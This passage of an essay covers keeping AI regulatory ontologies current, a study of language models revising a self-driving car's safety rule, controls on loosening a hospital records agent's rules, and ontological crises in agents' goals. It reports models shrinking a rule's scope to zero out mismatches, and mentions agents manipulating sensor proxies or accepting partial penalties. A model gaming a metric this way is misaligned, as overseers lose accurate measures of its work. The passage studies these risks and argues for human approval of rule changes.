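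The version history is weaker. The team published no releases for the intermediate texts because it wanted one stable release that matched the final act, so the changes are recorded only in the GitHub commit history. This was a reasonable way for a small team to limit its work, but its first papers on the two ontologies appeared in 2022 and 2023, when the act was still a draft. Anyone who used a term then would have to search the commits to find out what it meant. Mixing up drafts is a danger, as Lawniczak's translation of Article 5 showed.

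To make VAIR more comprehensive, Golpayegani and colleagues kept the purposes that the final act dropped from its list of high-risk uses. This helps people with old records, but users need a status and a date for each purpose to tell whether it is still in the act.

Some of the lag is outside the team's control. The act leaves many details to harmonized standards, and the deadline for these has passed without a full list. The team used ISO standards as substitutes, although their terms don't always match the act's. For example, ISO's definition of "risk" includes good outcomes as well as bad ones, while the act's covers only harm. The team may have to change the ontology again when the harmonized standards are available. The EU also amended the act in July 2026, two years after the last text on the team's list.

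To help the concepts last longer, the team proposed them to the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a World Wide Web Consortium community group maintains. The group accepted them by consensus, created new extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and expanded two existing ones. The DPV has a regular maintenance cycle, which a university project can't guarantee once its grants end. But AIRO and VAIR also remain available on their own, so the same concept now exists in two places and the copies could diverge.

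Few outsiders are in a position to notice if they do. Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 of 63 works citing AIRO reused it, and that eight of 58 works citing VAIR reused VAIR. IBM's research group was among those that reused AIRO. Only two studies had used AIRO through the DPV, and one was the rights-assessment ontology by Rintamäki and Pandit, who also helped write AIRO.

### Letting a model revise the rules

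A language model could draft many of these changes. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of this on a simulated self-driving car. The test used 198 runs, each labeled by whether the car stayed properly in its lane. A rule meant to describe the passing runs was wrong about 27 of the 198. For such mismatches, the method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the outcome. The model receives the original and changed inputs, along with a grammar of permitted formulas, and has to propose a minimal correction to the rule.

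All eight model variants reduced the mismatches from 27 to zero, but this result is less impressive because they were fitting the same 198 runs that the team used to score them. Under the study's definitions, a rule also gives no verdict on runs outside its conditions. If those runs don't count as mismatches, a model can remove mismatches by narrowing the rule's conditions, and a rule that applied to no runs would have zero mismatches.

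The models tended to narrow the rules. One revision changed "0 < ARG1" to "0 < ARG1 < 8", although nothing in the car's stated operating conditions supported a limit of 8. The explanations were a poor guide to the quality of the revisions, since models that changed more also tended to explain more. GPT-5 in thinking mode made small edits and scored only 0.5 out of 1 for its explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro added conditions and a new variable, and gave a well-organized reason for each.

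This was one rule for one system, the experts' ratings were partly subjective, and the models are old. Current models would probably make fewer formatting errors, but if the data don't determine where a limit should be, a better model can't infer it from them.

A tighter limit isn't necessarily safer. Suppose impostors posing as emergency clinicians have twice obtained a file from the records agent, both times at night. A model repairing rule 3 might restrict emergency releases to the daytime. That restriction would fit the log perfectly, but it would also refuse legitimate requests at night, such as one from Dr Pinto at three in the morning.

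Gaaloul and colleagues recommend a parser that rejects badly formed rules, simulations that look for failures beyond the original data, and a separate selection step that penalizes unnecessary edits. They also want the system to flag any new or tighter bound that the operating conditions don't support. They treat a revised rule as a hypothesis and "not an authorization to broaden the safety envelope". The hospital could let a model write proposals under the same conditions, as long as a person approves them and every new number has a source.

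### Gradual loosening

Staff complain when the agent refuses something, but hardly anybody complains when it releases a document, so the rules loosen over time. Suppose the hospital's definition of health information excludes ward statistics in which every count is ten or more. A researcher whose table contains a nine asks for an exception, and the drafters lower the threshold to nine. The next year, somebody asks for the same change for a table containing an eight. If each step releases another eight tables a year, five steps release 40 more a year, although nobody ever approved lowering the threshold from ten to five.

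A regression test against the previous version won't catch this, because each step is small. The hospital should also compare every new version with the last one the committee reviewed in full, and revisit the original reason for the threshold.

Changing a rule therefore needs rules of its own. Logicians have studied these too, and *Governing Governance* (2017) compares several formal accounts of when a rule change is itself lawful. For the records agent, a sensible arrangement might be:

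- The privacy officer on duty may tighten a rule alone, but the change lapses after a week unless the committee confirms it.
- Loosening a rule takes two approvals, from the privacy officer and from somebody who represents patients.
- The agent and the team that runs it may propose changes but not approve them, because they benefit when more requests go through.
- Changing this list takes the same two approvals. Otherwise, anyone who wanted a lower threshold could first change who has to sign.

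People can loosen a boundary without editing the rule, for example by moving a class out from under HealthInformation, adding an address to the directory, or lowering the classifier's confidence threshold for labeling documents from 90% to 70%. Any change that turns a refusal into a permission in the tests should therefore need two signatures, whichever file it is in.

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests recording where each goal came from, its priority and who had authority over it, so that a system can detect unauthorized changes. These records would show if somebody lowered a threshold without permission, but not whether a given threshold is too low. The paper accepts that ontologies cannot determine which values a system should adopt.

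### Ontological crises

Sometimes a term in a rule stops referring to anything. The hospital's definition of a psychotherapy note requires the note to be in a separate file. Suppose the hospital moves to a records system without files, in which each user sees a selection from one large database. New notes will not be in separate files, so the reasoner won't classify them as psychotherapy notes, and rule 4 won't protect them. The reasoner won't report an error, because the ontology is still consistent.

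*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the same problem in an agent's goals. An agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. It can't plan until somebody or something translates the goal into the terms of the new model.

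Designers could instead define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which exist in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent care about the room, and the reading is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

The proposed solution is a mapping, φ, from the new model to the old one. For each state in the new model, φ gives a probability for each state in the old model. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

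U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), summed over all old states t

To find φ, the method also looks for a reverse mapping, φ⁻¹, and chooses the pair that makes the two models imitate each other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The mapped models should also predict the same observations. In symbols, the method minimizes

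Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), plus the same terms with the models swapped,

where the sum covers all actions. T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions for an action, A₀ and A₁ are their predictions of what the agent will observe, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The names of the states play no part.

In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It discovers that there are five squares. The best mapping that the program found was:

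| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old goal gave a value of 1 to square 4 and 0 to the rest. The translated goal gives 1 to the new square 5 and 0 to the rest, so the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

A prohibition would be more awkward. If the agent had been forbidden to enter the old square 3, the new square 4 would be forbidden and the new square 3 would be half forbidden. An agent that weighs penalties might accept half the penalty and enter. A policy engine must either allow or forbid an action, and the cautious choice is to forbid any new state that might correspond to a forbidden old one until a person has reviewed it.

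de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large models. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck on several inferior mappings, and the published one is the best of ten attempts. The records agent also has no explicit table of values to translate. Its exposure to the problem is through the definitions in the ontology and the classifier that applies them.

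A later essay, *how toy models of ontology changes can be misleading*, objects that such a problem may have no answer. An agent has learned to make diamonds out of carbon-12, the common form of carbon, and then comes across carbon-13, which is slightly heavier. Everything it has learned is consistent with either counting or not counting a carbon-13 diamond, so a method that picks one adds an assumption. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, that purpose can determine whether carbon-13 counts. Otherwise, the designers have to decide how they want to extend the goal.

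This seems right for the hospital too. Comparing the two records systems will not show whether a note in the new database is "separate". The purpose of rule 4, to protect what patients tell their therapists, suggests an answer, but someone with authority has to adopt it. Changes much smaller than a revolution in physics can raise the same question. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, places small novelties and complete changes of ontology on one continuum.

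In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead study when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. They assume that each agent's concepts fully account for the connection between the two parts. Under these assumptions, the first agent can be sure that its concept translates into the second agent's terms exactly when the concept can be determined from either part alone.

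Temperature in a container of gas comes close to meeting this condition. Any sizable region gives almost the same temperature, and once you know it, the details of one region tell you practically nothing about a distant one. Whatever explains the connection between the regions must therefore contain the temperature, even if the other agent has no word for it. The result also holds approximately. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias usually agree on which side is more common. An agent that thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can then work out the more common side with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip.

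The theorem doesn't supply the translation, and many legal concepts fail its condition. For example, whether the law counts two pages of a therapist's notes as a psychotherapy note depends on where the hospital keeps them, which neither page reveals. "Temperature" is much more likely to carry over to a new model than "psychotherapy note". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents a first answer to the translation problem. It also mentions a different approach, Eisenstat's condensation, which studies how an agent's concepts form from its predictions.

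None of this is ready for a hospital to use, but a much simpler check would catch the missing files. Before replacing a records system, the drafters can list every term whose definition relies on the old system and write down what it will rely on in the new one. After the move, they can count the new members of each class. If the psychiatric ward produced 40 psychotherapy notes a week before the move and none in the week after, the definition has almost certainly stopped working.
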